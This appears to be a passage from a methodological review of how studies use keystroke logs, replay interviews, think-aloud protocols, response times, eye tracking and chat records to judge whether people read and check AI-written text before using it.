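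human edit ratio = (words typed + words deleted) ÷ (words typed + words deleted + words pasted from ChatGPT)

Suppose a student types a 400-word essay, asks ChatGPT to improve it, and replaces the draft with a 400-word revision. The contribution ratio is 0, because none of the typed words remain. The edit ratio is 800/1,200, or 0.67. A student who pastes in a 400-word essay from ChatGPT and changes nothing scores 0 on both. The final essays would look equally dependent on AI, although the first student had worked out an argument before asking ChatGPT for help. Eleven students roughly fitted the first pattern and 14 fitted the second.

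At the other extreme, 37 students submitted essays they had typed almost entirely themselves. When Jelson and colleagues replayed some of these sessions, they found that one student had taken ideas from ChatGPT's response to the assignment and then written the essay independently. Another had requested a full essay and used it only as a reference. Neither student pasted anything from these responses, so counting pasted words would not detect ChatGPT's influence. Any AI sentences that students retyped by hand would also be counted as the students' own.

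Testing writers later can reveal more about what they took in. Contractor and Reyes gave their students a test immediately after the essay and asked for another essay a week later, both to be done without AI. They also read the chat records to see how students had used AI for the first essay. Some had it explain the topic and do part of the writing. The detector flagged 57 percent of these students' text as AI-generated, yet on the immediate test they scored 0.58 standard deviations above the students who had no AI for the essay. They had evidently learned about the subject, even though much of their wording seems to have come from a chatbot.

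The detector flagged 86 percent of the text from students who used AI only to do the work. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote unaided. This group probably contained fewer than ten students, and all the students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in ability or interest from the start.

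## Think-aloud studies and interviews over replayed sessions

A keystroke log can show that a student deleted ChatGPT's second paragraph, but not whether she thought it was false, found it dull or had run over the word limit. To learn that, researchers have to ask her, and they have two main ways to do it. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work. In a replay interview, they watch a reconstruction of their session and explain what they did at each point.

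### How asking can change the answer

In 1980, Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, and that speaking changes their thinking only when the instructions make them report something they would not otherwise have attended to. Saying the words already in one's head is therefore the mildest form of thinking aloud. Describing an image or an action takes more work because the speaker has to find the words. Giving reasons takes the most work and is the most likely to change what people do.

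When a researcher asks for a reason, someone who would have accepted a suggestion without thinking has to look for one, and may not find one. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, found that students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41 percent of flawed AI suggestions, compared with 65 percent for students who did not. The students who gave justifications accepted sound suggestions no less often.

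Even a gentle instruction to keep talking can affect people. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 university employees how thinking aloud had affected them during a 30-minute web search, done without AI, about the gut and the brain. Seven said it slowed them down, five said it made them choose more deliberately, and five said it led them to check their own understanding. One took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid. But eight felt that talking divided their attention, which could make a person check less.

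These are people's own impressions, and there was no silent group for comparison. Still, several of the effects would make users of an AI assistant look more careful than they normally are, so a think-aloud study that finds careful users is weaker evidence than one that finds careless users.

A replay interview doesn't interrupt the work, but it relies on memory. People forget what they were thinking and fill the gaps with plausible reasons that they didn't have at the time. The replay shows them which suggestions appeared, in what order, and whether they accepted them, so they don't have to remember those details. But the log records only events, so people can still invent reasons for what they did. Unread acceptance is especially easy to miss. For example, Ana might paste in a paragraph without reading it, then read it for the first time during the replay and explain why she agrees with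 it.

### Nineteen writers watch themselves write

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed replay study of AI-assisted writing. The researchers asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about the effect of social media on society. An assistant built on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, suggested text at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to receive suggestions that either praised or criticised social media.

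Each writer then joined a video call for 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer played the session back and stopped it when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted, changed or rejected one. The questions included what the writer had planned to say before the suggestion appeared and how much of the suggestion they had read. Interviewers told writers that they did not have to justify their decisions, but the interview guide included the question "Why did you accept this suggestion?", which invites a justification.

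Bhat and colleagues divide what people described into three steps. First, the suggestion captured the writer's attention, often before the writer had finished forming a thought. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one participant, a trained writer. "I'm reading the sentence." This participant tried typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

Next, writers decided whether to include the text, mostly based on whether they agreed with it. Some accepted a suggestion as long as it did not contradict what they were going to say. Their other reasons match the explanations based on effort, fluency and defaults. One participant said that judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. Another thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, and began to believe the text. A third thought of suggestions as "more like a default". Writers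 rejected text that did not sound like them, described something they had not experienced, or seemed too one-sided.

Finally, they personalized the text by shortening sentences, swapping in words they used more often and adding examples from their own lives. Some of these edits changed the meaning. One participant cut "overall" from a claim that social media was good for society overall, because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. More often the framing survived, and one writer described the result as the same ideas in different words. Suggestions could also influence an essay when people disagreed with them. Two people wanted to argue against a suggestion, and so wrote about a subject the assistant had introduced.

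Two participants gave the clearest accounts of accepting suggestions they had only partly read. At first they read each suggestion in full before accepting it. After about four sentences they trusted the assistant and began pressing Tab before they had finished reading. Four good suggestions are weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. Even if one in five suggestions were unacceptable, four in a row would be acceptable about 41 percent of the time. But a mistake in this essay would have had almost no consequences for them, so reading less may have been reasonable.

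By contrast, three participants found the assistant a constant intrusion. One disagreed with its suggestions, which favoured social media, the trained writer disliked the direction it was taking the essay, and the third found the assistant unoriginal. The first still accepted a few suggestions, partly to see how the tool worked.

Nineteen interviews can show that people behave in these ways, but not how often. The assistant was also unusual in offering a single, slanted completion at almost every pause.

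### Where the saved time went

For a larger sample, Bhat and colleagues used the logs of an earlier experiment that three of them had helped to run. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without an assistant, a third with one that favoured social media, and a third with one that criticised it. Bhat and colleagues removed incomplete records and sessions of unusual length, which left 1,291.

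Writers with an assistant took an average of 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in 248 or 250 seconds instead of 269. The median writer with an assistant accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay, or 25 percent, and the median time was about 10 percent shorter.

Longer pauses may account for some of the remaining time. A suggestion appeared only after the writer paused for about two seconds, and it vanished when typing resumed, so the time suggestions spent on screen is also a measure of how long people paused. Suggestions were on screen for between 109 and 112 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that they would have been on screen for 72 seconds in the control group, which had no assistant.

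Subtracting these pauses from the whole session gives a rough account of the time, in seconds:

| | Without assistant | With assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 269 | 249 | −20 |
| Pauses long enough for a suggestion | 72 | 110 | +38 |
| Everything else, mainly typing | 197 | 139 | −58 |

On these figures, the assistant cut the time in the last row by about 29 percent, close to the 31 percent of text it supplied. Writers then spent about two-thirds of the time saved on longer pauses.

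Bhat and colleagues conclude that people spent at least the extra 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions, although their own figures imply 37 to 40. They call this conservative because writers may also have read suggestions during pauses they would have taken anyway. That is fair, but other details of the original experiment could make the estimate too high. The software revealed each suggestion letter by letter, and writers accepted suggestions one word at a time, so some of the extra time may have gone on waiting for text and pressing Tab. Jakesch and colleagues also put the delay before a suggestion at about 1.5 seconds. If Bhat and colleagues assumed two seconds in their calculation for the control group, they would have missed some of that group's pauses. The assistant took up people's time, but we can't tell from the logs how much of it they spent reading suggestions or judging them.

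The statistics also contain an unexplained discrepancy. A regression that compares average times in three groups of writers should have three fewer degrees of freedom than there are sessions, or 1,288 for a sample of 1,291. Bhat and colleagues report 1,512, which implies 1,515 sessions, more than the 1,506 in the original experiment. The regression's estimates match the average times they report, so those averages may come from the same larger set and could include sessions that the researchers meant to exclude. The saving looks small either way, but the 7.5 percent figure is only approximate, with margins of error running from about 1 to 14 percent.

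### From the suggestions into the essays

If writers had accepted only suggestions that matched what they already meant to say, the assistant would have changed their wording but not their topics. To test this, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as privacy, mental health and contact with friends and family.

Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the essays by people who used it. Across all 20 topics and both assistants, an increase of 10 percentage points in a topic's share of the suggestions was associated with an increase of 6.4 points in its share of the essays. The frequency of topics in the suggestions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their frequency in the essays.

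Much of this came from text that people had accepted, but the pattern also appeared in words they typed themselves. In the typed words, the same 10-point difference in suggestions was associated with a 2.4-point difference in writing, and suggestions accounted for 51 percent of the variation. For each suggestion a person saw on a topic, their essay had about 4.4 more words on that topic, about two of which they had typed.

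Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic also multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when only typed words counted. If 20 percent of writers would otherwise mention a topic, that would raise the share to about 50 percent, or to 29 percent when only typed words counted.

These correlations somewhat exaggerate the assistant's influence, because the software continued whatever the writer had begun. A person who opened with a story about addiction was likely to get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups is more reliable, because people were assigned to groups at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect on opinions, with each assistant making writers about twice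 as likely to argue for its side.

### "Do I agree?" and "What do I think?"

Jakesch and colleagues found that only 11.5 percent of sentences came entirely from the assistant. About one participant in four accepted nothing, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from it. The interviews suggest that people usually read at least part of a suggestion before accepting it. According to Bhat and colleagues, they considered whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of working out what they thought about social media.

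Asking "do I agree?" tests a suggestion against the writer's own knowledge, and should catch a claim the writer knows to be false. But it can't reveal what the suggestions leave out. A series of true statements that all favour one side will pass, and the result resembles an omission error. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but ended up accepting criticisms because "they weren't wrong".

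Other readers check AI text for qualities that have even less to do with accuracy. Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, interviewed 12 students about messages they had written with AI, such as emails to instructors. The students checked whether the text looked AI-generated and whether it sounded like them, but both checks could miss an error such as a wrong deadline.

Bhat's participants felt fully in control because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion. One denied that the assistant had influenced their essay at all, because they had rejected some of its suggestions. The writers controlled what happened to each suggestion but not which ideas the assistant offered, and choosing from a one-sided list can produce a one-sided essay even if no choice feels forced.

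In the larger experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10 percent of those whose views it supported noticed the imbalance, compared with 30 percent of those whose views it opposed. In the first group, 34 percent thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, as did about 20 percent in the second. Yet in a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had used an assistant that favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of people who had used no assistant.

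Some of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. A 10-point difference between groups could arise if the assistant changed the answers of about one person in ten, and the other nine would then be right to say that it had not changed their opinion. The effect on what people wrote seems to have been wider, but that is also an average. The interviews provide some evidence about individuals. One participant noticed during the replay that the essay had moved away from its original neutral position, and was comfortable with that because the text had always been open to change. However, the interviewers were looking for influence, and one question they asked was whether a suggestion had inspired the sentence that followed it.

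In two further experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues again found that attitudes moved toward the assistant's position (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that about 30 percent of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and that their attitudes shifted too. A log of acceptances would have missed the influence on these people.

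These results are evidence that people can adopt ideas without noticing, and they apply most directly to assistants whose suggestions favor one side. Nobody graded the essays for quality, so the results don't show overreliance.

### Students who talk while they write

A think-aloud study at Kennesaw State University in Georgia was more reassuring. Jeanne Law, a professor of English there, described it in an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished. Twenty undergraduates spent 20 minutes on an essay about whether perfection is worth striving for. They used AI as they normally would and recorded themselves thinking aloud. The researchers left the room so the students would feel less observed.

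Many students asked AI for ideas at the start and then drafted on their own. Others used it when they were stuck, or told it to try again when its output strayed from the assignment. Law concludes that students rarely accept AI text without editing it and keep control of their argument and final phrasing.

Law reports in *Thinking With Machines* that all 18 students adapted what the AI gave them rather than purely copying it. Fourteen had a mixed attitude to checking, three were sceptical and one was trusting. Law sums this up as 17 of the 18 being less than fully trusting, but 15 were also less than fully sceptical. Some comments do show students looking for something to check against. One complained that the AI kept referring to psychological research without naming any.

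The study is stronger evidence that students edit than that they verify. Like Carla, these students may have rewritten text without checking it, and Law planted no errors that could have shown whether they did. Although the students were alone in the room, they were still being recorded, and a student who has to narrate an essay for researchers may hesitate to paste one in. The group of 18 was larger than the four students who tried Welzel and Vincent's similarity display, but it was still small. Even if it were a random sample, finding no copiers would be compatible with a true rate of about 15 percent. Law describes the results as preliminary and is expanding the study to 100 students.

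In *Exploring How EFL Students Talk To and Through AI to Develop Texts*, Woo (2026) analysed screen recordings of 44 secondary school students in Hong Kong who used chatbots for an English writing task. The AI was mostly responsible for the text in 52 percent of cases, and the student was in 25 percent. Thinking aloud may explain some of the contrast with Kennesaw State, but Woo's students were also younger and writing in a foreign language, so there is no way to tell how much.

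People sometimes admit to accepting text mechanically. In *Exploring English for academic purposes learners' engagement with ChatGPT-4 in academic writing* (Du and Chen, 2026), eight learners in China watched recordings of their own revision sessions within 48 hours. Some had weighed ChatGPT's suggestions and could explain why they rejected them, while others had accepted them with little evaluation. People in replay interviews therefore don't always come up with a reason afterward for accepting text unread, though some may.

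Pang, Zuo and Li (2026) combined the two methods in *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*. Five student teachers of mathematics in China thought aloud as they planned lessons with AI, and later explained their decisions while watching a video of the session. For each of 34 decisions, the researchers recorded where the idea came from, what the student teacher did with it, the reason given, and whether the lesson plan reflected that reason.

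Pang and colleagues counted a decision as the student teacher's own if it rested on a reason independent of the AI, such as knowledge of the pupils or a mathematical argument. A decision could qualify even if the student teacher kept the AI's exact words, so this method would distinguish Ben from Ana. The student teachers kept authority over 16 decisions, shared it with the AI in 12 and gave it up in six. Those six include cases where someone noticed a problem in the plan and left it there, so not all of them were unread acceptances. The researchers chose the five people for variety, so the proportions are weak evidence about student teachers in general.

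The amount a person edited was a poor indicator of who had made the decision, and so were visible efforts to verify. In four of the 34 decisions, a student teacher doubted something the AI had written and then asked the same AI whether it was right.

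## What response times and eye movements show about reading

Timestamped message logs can cover hundreds of thousands of exchanges, while replay interviews reach only a few people at a time. Researchers can use the timestamps to work out whether a user had enough time to read a reply before responding to it.

### The reading-speed test

A response-time gap is the time between when AI output arrives and when the user next acts. Multiplying it by a reading speed gives a limit on how much the user could have read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of 18,573 people and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 400-word reply takes about 101 seconds to read, and someone who responds after 15 seconds has had time to read about 60 words.

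Some people read faster than average, so a careful test also uses higher reading speeds. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is about 800 words a minute, in a laboratory set-up that shows words one after another in the same spot so that readers don't have to move their eyes.

| Reading speed (words a minute) | Words read in 15 seconds | Time needed for 400 words |
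|---|---|---|
| 175 | 44 | 137 seconds |
| 238 | 60 | 101 seconds |
| 300 | 75 | 80 seconds |
| 800 | 200 | 30 seconds |

Even at 800 words a minute, the user would get through only half the reply in 15 seconds. A gap of 40 seconds rules out a full reading for nearly everyone, but not for the fastest reader on record.

The test works in only one direction, because a gap can contain several things:

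gap = reading + thinking + typing + everything else

A short gap between an AI's reply and the user's response can show that the user did not read the reply in full. A long gap does not show that they did, because reading may have taken up all of the gap, part of it or none. A user who responds after ten minutes may have read the reply four times or spent the time on something else.

Subtracting the typing time makes the limit tighter:

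words read ≤ reading speed × (gap − typing time)

Suppose Ana sends a 20-word message 45 seconds after a reply arrives. If she types 40 words a minute, she spent 30 seconds typing and had 15 left for reading, enough for about 60 words. If typing time isn't subtracted, she would seem to have had time for almost 180. But she may type faster or paste in a question she wrote earlier, which would have left her more time to read. To be sure that she didn't read the reply, a researcher should assume fast typing as well as fast reading.

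Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so users can also start reading before a reply is complete. If the log records only when the reply finished, the researcher should add the time the reply took to appear to the time available for reading. This makes little difference for a fast model. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, put the output speed of GPT-5 models at about 99 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, 400 words would appear in five or six seconds, during which an average reader would read about 20 words.

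The way text appears can also change what people think of it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. Sometimes the site generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, and sometimes it displayed a stored one all at once. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once, and voters called it incorrect more often in the second case. People who had checked the claims against another source would have had no reason to judge the same text differently. Visitors may have skimmed the text that appeared all at once or assumed that less work had gone into it, but the votes cannot show which.

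Someone who fails the reading-speed test may still have checked the reply. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have different "gears", except for the difference between reading and scanning. Someone who wants only the attendance figure can scan a long reply for it in a few seconds and then look it up in the register. If Ana asks for one change to a draft she has already read, she only needs to find the sentence that changed. The test also covers only the time before her next action, and she may go back to the reply later.

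### Gaps in everyday logs

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations, with message times for ChatGPT and Grok. After removing the longest 1 percent of times, they found that users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to respond to ChatGPT and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) to respond to Grok. The average ChatGPT reply contained 1,230 tokens. In English that would be roughly 900 words, or about four minutes' reading, so users must have spent most of the average gap on something else.

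Users took longer on average to respond to longer replies, up to about 4,000 to 6,000 characters, after which the average levelled off. But reply length explained almost none of the variation in individual response times, about 0.1 percent for ChatGPT (correlation 0.034) and 0.04 percent for Grok (correlation 0.021).

A correlation this low could occur even if everyone read every word of the replies, so it is weak evidence that people don't read them. If everyone did, with reading times that had a standard deviation of two minutes, and unrelated interruptions gave the gaps a standard deviation of one hour, the correlation between reply length and gap would be 2/60, or 0.033. The levelling-off could mean that people give up on very long replies, but this evidence is also weak because long absences can obscure differences in reading time. People also chose which conversations to share, and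 may have picked ones they had taken some trouble over.

The gaps are shorter in SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of logs from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. The median wait for a human message is about 86 seconds. One wait in ten lasts more than about 15 minutes, one in a hundred lasts more than 11 hours, and the longest lasted about 31 days. These long waits pull the mean up to around 40 minutes, which makes the mean alone a very misleading measure of a typical response.

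An average reader can get through about 340 words in 86 seconds, or fewer after subtracting typing time. TraceLab's timings don't establish that half of all users read no more than that, because they run from the previous event of any kind to each human message. When a developer sends two messages in quick succession, the wait between them counts too, although there was no new reply to read. Developers can also follow an agent's progress while it works, or inspect the changed files in another program. To apply the reading-speed test, a researcher would need to know how much text each developer received and when it first appeared.

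### Separating reading from writing

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a better measure in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, an experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a chatbot. To see whether participants were paying attention, the researchers split the time between each chatbot message and the participant's response at the first keystroke, counting the time before it as reading and the time after it as writing.

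The median reading time was about 30 seconds and the median writing time 30 to 45 seconds, with both falling as the conversation went on. Writing therefore took up at least half of a typical gap. At 240 words a minute, participants paused before typing for only long enough to read about 120 words. A researcher who knew only the total gap, roughly 60 to 75 seconds, would overestimate this at 240 to 300 words.

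This method avoids having to guess how fast people type, but its "reading time" is just the pause before the first keystroke. That pause includes thinking and distraction, and it leaves out any later reading. Someone might type "I disagree" and then reread the message to find a reason. To set a strict upper limit on reading time, a researcher would still have to take the whole gap between message and reply and subtract only the minimum time needed for typing.

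Kim and colleagues conclude that participants consistently took time to read, and report that the time per character matches the reading speed found in an earlier eye-tracking study. The participants were paid volunteers discussing an issue they had chosen, and each had to write their own response. Their times are weaker evidence of how long an employee looks at a paragraph that needs only a click to accept.

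### What a fixation measures

Eye tracking can help explain a long gap before a response, for example by showing whether the user was looking at the screen. When people read, their eyes jump from point to point and take in most of the text during the pauses, or fixations. Researchers often use the number of fixations to gauge how widely someone explored the screen, and their length to gauge how much effort it took to understand what was there.

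*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark. Each student had 20 minutes for each of two programming tasks and could use ChatGPT for one. The researchers expected longer fixations without AI, because students would have to study the task diagrams and build the solution themselves. They found no significant difference in the number or length of fixations.

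Two other measures did differ. In the first task, students with ChatGPT had a lower value on a brain-activity ratio that tends to rise with mental effort. In the second, students with ChatGPT blinked more. People tend to blink less during demanding reading, so Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs that students were less mentally engaged when the AI did part of the work. But each difference appeared in only one task, and no student did the same task both with and without AI. Students may also have blinked more while they waited for ChatGPT to answer.

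Students may have read ChatGPT's code less carefully than their own even though the study found no difference in fixations. The measures cover 60-second windows, not individual suggestions, so a student could look less at the diagrams and more at ChatGPT's answers, or glance at the answers, copy them and look elsewhere, without changing the averages.

The same kind of fixation can also have different causes. Su and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 53 programmers reading three short programs. One appeared all at once, one character by character, and one in an order that followed its structure. Programmers made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared gradually. They may have been thinking harder about each piece, or keeping their eyes on one spot while they waited for the next. Su and colleagues warn that one gaze pattern can reflect different mental processes, and cite experiments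 in which changing the display altered eye movements but not comprehension.

A fixation shows that the eyes stopped on some words, but not whether the reader judged them. Ana could look at "12 percent" for half a second and believe it, doubt it or think about something else. Looking at the suggestion for longer isn't the same as checking it, either. Ben had to look away from the paragraph and at the register to check the figure, so a measure of attention to the AI's text would not have recorded the check.

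Gaze data are most useful alongside a measure of performance. Burelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues that combined eye tracking with records of how developers validated AI-written code. Developers who knew where the code came from performed better but had a higher mental workload. Because their performance improved, it is reasonable to think that the extra effort went into checking.

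### Predicting preferences and overreliance

Webcam and mouse data are less precise than data from laboratory eye trackers, but researchers can collect them from people working at home. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from 59 paid online workers, who asked chatbots 1,336 questions in total about topics they wanted to know more about and rated the replies. Software estimated where each person was looking about ten times a second.

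On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a reply. They reached the end of short replies quickly and then looked back over them, but moved through long replies more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Individuals varied widely, with some reading steadily to the end, some stopping partway and going back, and some barely reading the reply, even though they had to rate it.

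The full range is probably wider. Chang and colleagues removed 24 of their 83 workers after checking for people who had spent little time looking at the replies or had written weak summaries of the conversation. A badly calibrated webcam can make a careful reader look inattentive, but these exclusions, like those in Welzel and Vincent's experiment, may have removed some of the people most likely to accept text unread.

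Mouse position followed gaze closely only for medium and long replies, because people had to move the mouse to the text to scroll. This suggests using scrolling as another test of reading. A user who never scrolled to the off-screen end of a reply cannot have read it there, but scrolling past the end doesn't prove that they read it.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Models that used only the text were right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data was right 64 percent of the time. Removing the gaze data lowered this to 63 percent, and removing the mouse data lowered it to 61 percent. In a laboratory study of 24 people, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, also found that people read preferred replies differently from rejected ones. Neither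 result shows whether readers noticed mistakes, because a person can read all of a false reply and still like it.

Liu and colleagues came closer to predicting overreliance itself, because they could count how many of the errors they had planted went uncorrected. They split participants' mouse and keyboard logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 were consistent enough to keep, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low overreliance.

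In the trip-planning task, people in the high groups copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those in the low groups did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the article-summarising and trip-planning tasks, people in the high groups never started by scrolling through the instructions without touching the chatbot. In the quiz, people in the high groups went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, while those in the low groups read its answer and then finished the ranking on their own.

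Part of the link with copying comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues scored trip planning by the share of 20 planted errors that ended up in the itinerary, so people who pasted more of the chatbot's text would tend to score higher even if they checked each sentence as carefully as everyone else. The scoring less easily explains the link with reading the instructions, but people who read them may be more conscientious in general.

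One of the patterns suggests that a pause is not a reliable sign of thought. In the quiz, a long pause followed by typing and deleting in the chat window was associated with high overreliance. Only nine people showed this pattern, described earlier as hesitation before accepting an error. A program that treated every long pause as a sign of checking would have classed them as careful. Liu and colleagues present their patterns as a starting point for detecting overreliance as it happens, but have not built a detector.

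### Reading one session

Suppose the charity's software keeps this log while Ana writes next year's report with an AI assistant:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A 400-word draft starts to appear |
| 10:00:06 | The draft is complete |
| 10:00:21 | Ana starts typing |
| 10:00:27 | She sends "Make it more cheerful" |
| 10:00:36 | A 410-word revision is complete |
| 10:12:36 | She copies the whole revision |
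| 10:12:40 | She pastes it into her report |
| 10:13:10 | She opens the attendance register |
| 10:13:35 | She returns to the report and changes "12 percent" to "11 percent" |
| 10:13:50 | She sends the report to her manager |

Ana did not read all of the first draft before she asked for changes. Even if she started with the first word and kept reading while she typed, she had only 27 seconds, enough for about 107 words at an average reading speed and 360 at the fastest confirmed speed. But she had little reason to keep reading once she disliked the tone, and she never used that draft, so she did not accept it unread.

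The 12-minute gap before she copied the revision is much harder to interpret. Reading 410 words takes about 103 seconds at an average speed, so she could have read the revision almost seven times, or she could have been away from her desk. After pasting it, she had the report open for 45 seconds before she sent it, not counting her visit to the register. That is enough time to read about 180 words, so if she was away during the gap, she probably sent more than half of the text without reading it properly.

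The changed figure is the best evidence that she checked something. The assistant had written "12 percent", and she changed it to "11 percent" right after spending 25 seconds in the register, so she probably looked it up. The log doesn't show whether 11 percent is right, or whether she questioned the claim that the new timetable had caused the increase. If the original figure had matched the register, she would have had nothing to change, and the only trace of her check would have been 25 seconds in another window, which could equally have been a wrong click or a search for something else.

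An eye tracker could show whether Ana was at her desk during the 12 minutes and whether she looked at the sentence about the timetable, but not why she left it in.

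## Chat records from everyday use

Message times can show that a user replied too soon to have read an answer. The messages can also show doubt, as when a user asks where an answer came from or says that it is wrong. Chat records cover people who wanted the answer for their own purposes rather than for an experimenter's task. However, the records don't identify which answers were correct or include what people did in other windows.

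### The AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week of January 2026. It draws on a list of 24 behaviours that two professors developed with Anthropic to describe safe and effective use of AI. Eleven of these can appear in a chat, and a Claude model judged whether each one occurred at all in each conversation.

In 85.7 percent of the conversations, users built on an earlier reply instead of accepting the first answer and moving on to a new task. Users can build on a reply without checking it, for example by asking for a more cheerful draft. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 percent of conversations and checked facts in 8.7 percent.

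The sample also left out conversations with only one exchange, so it would not include someone who asked a question, copied the answer and closed the window. If half of all conversations were that short (an invented figure), users would have built on a reply in only about 43 percent of the total.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9 percent of the conversations where they built on replies and 3.2 percent of the others. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and treat the first answer as a starting point. But questioning an answer is a way of building on it, so the two measures overlap. Users also have more chances to show any behaviour in a longer conversation. If they had a 3 percent chance per message of questioning the reasoning, they would do so at least once in 6 percent of two-message conversations and 26 percent of ten-message ones, without being any more careful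 in the longer ones.

Anthropic was studying its own product, using its own model as the judge, and its advice would lead people to use Claude more, though it did publish some unflattering results. It gives no figures for how often the model's judgements matched a human reader's. Those figures matter most for rare behaviours. If the model wrongly detected fact-checking in 4 percent of all conversations, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 8.7 percent in which it reported fact-checking.

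### Whether polished output discourages checking

In 12.3 percent of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations but did less to evaluate the result.

| Behaviour | All conversations | Without artifact | With artifact | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on earlier replies | 85.7% | 84.5% | 94.1% | +9.7 |
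| Clarifies the goal | 51.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | +14.7 |
| Gives examples of what is wanted | 41.1% | 39.5% | 52.9% | +13.4 |
| Specifies a format | 30.0% | 28.3% | 42.8% | +14.5 |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 21.0% | 15.8% | −5.2 |
| Questions the reasoning | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.0% | −3.1 |
| Checks facts | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% | −3.7 |

The last column gives the difference between the two percentages, in percentage points. (Some entries differ by 0.1 from what the table implies, presumably because of rounding.) Users checked facts in 5.5 percent of conversations with artifacts, compared with 9.2 percent of the others. That is a drop of 3.7 points, or about 40 percent in relative terms. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds far more dramatic. Users checked facts in about 66 of the 1,209 conversations with artifacts. At the rate found in the other conversations, they would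 have done so in about 111, or about 45 more.

Anthropic compared conversations that produced artifacts with conversations that did not, but it did not measure how polished the output was. The Decoder, a technology news site, claimed in a headline that polished AI output "makes users less likely to check for errors". Anthropic mentions this as one possible explanation for its results, and it would fit the idea that readers take fluency as a sign of expertise. However, Claude's ordinary answers are usually fluent too.

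The two groups of conversations also involved different tasks. A person designing a web page may have few facts to check, while someone asking about a medicine has several. The samples are large enough that the differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences could still come from the tasks.

One difference between the groups does support the headline finding. Users built on replies more often when there was an artifact, and conversations where users do this generally contain more questioning. Roughly adjusting for this widens the gap in questioning Claude's reasoning from about 3 points to about 4.5. A better test would randomly assign people to see the same document as either a finished page or plain text in the chat, then compare how many errors they caught.

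### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

That test would have to count errors, because people can check an artifact without telling Claude. They can run the code, open the app or show the document to a colleague. The number of checks that appear in a chat record therefore depends on where people check as well as how often:

visible checks = conversations with a check × share of those in which the check appears in the chat

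Suppose people check facts in 40 percent of conversations, whether the AI gives an ordinary answer or produces an artifact. If the check appears in the chat 23 percent of the time for ordinary answers and 14 percent of the time for artifacts, the records will show checks in 9.2 and 5.6 percent of conversations, respectively. These rates are almost exactly Anthropic's figures, even though people in this example check both equally often. If running the code counts as checking, people might even check artifacts more often.

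Later in 2026, Anthropic asked about this directly for *How people check Claude's work*, in which an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. When describing recent work, 51 percent said they had compared Claude's output with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, their own data or another person. Anthropic had expected most people to say they read through the output for obvious errors.

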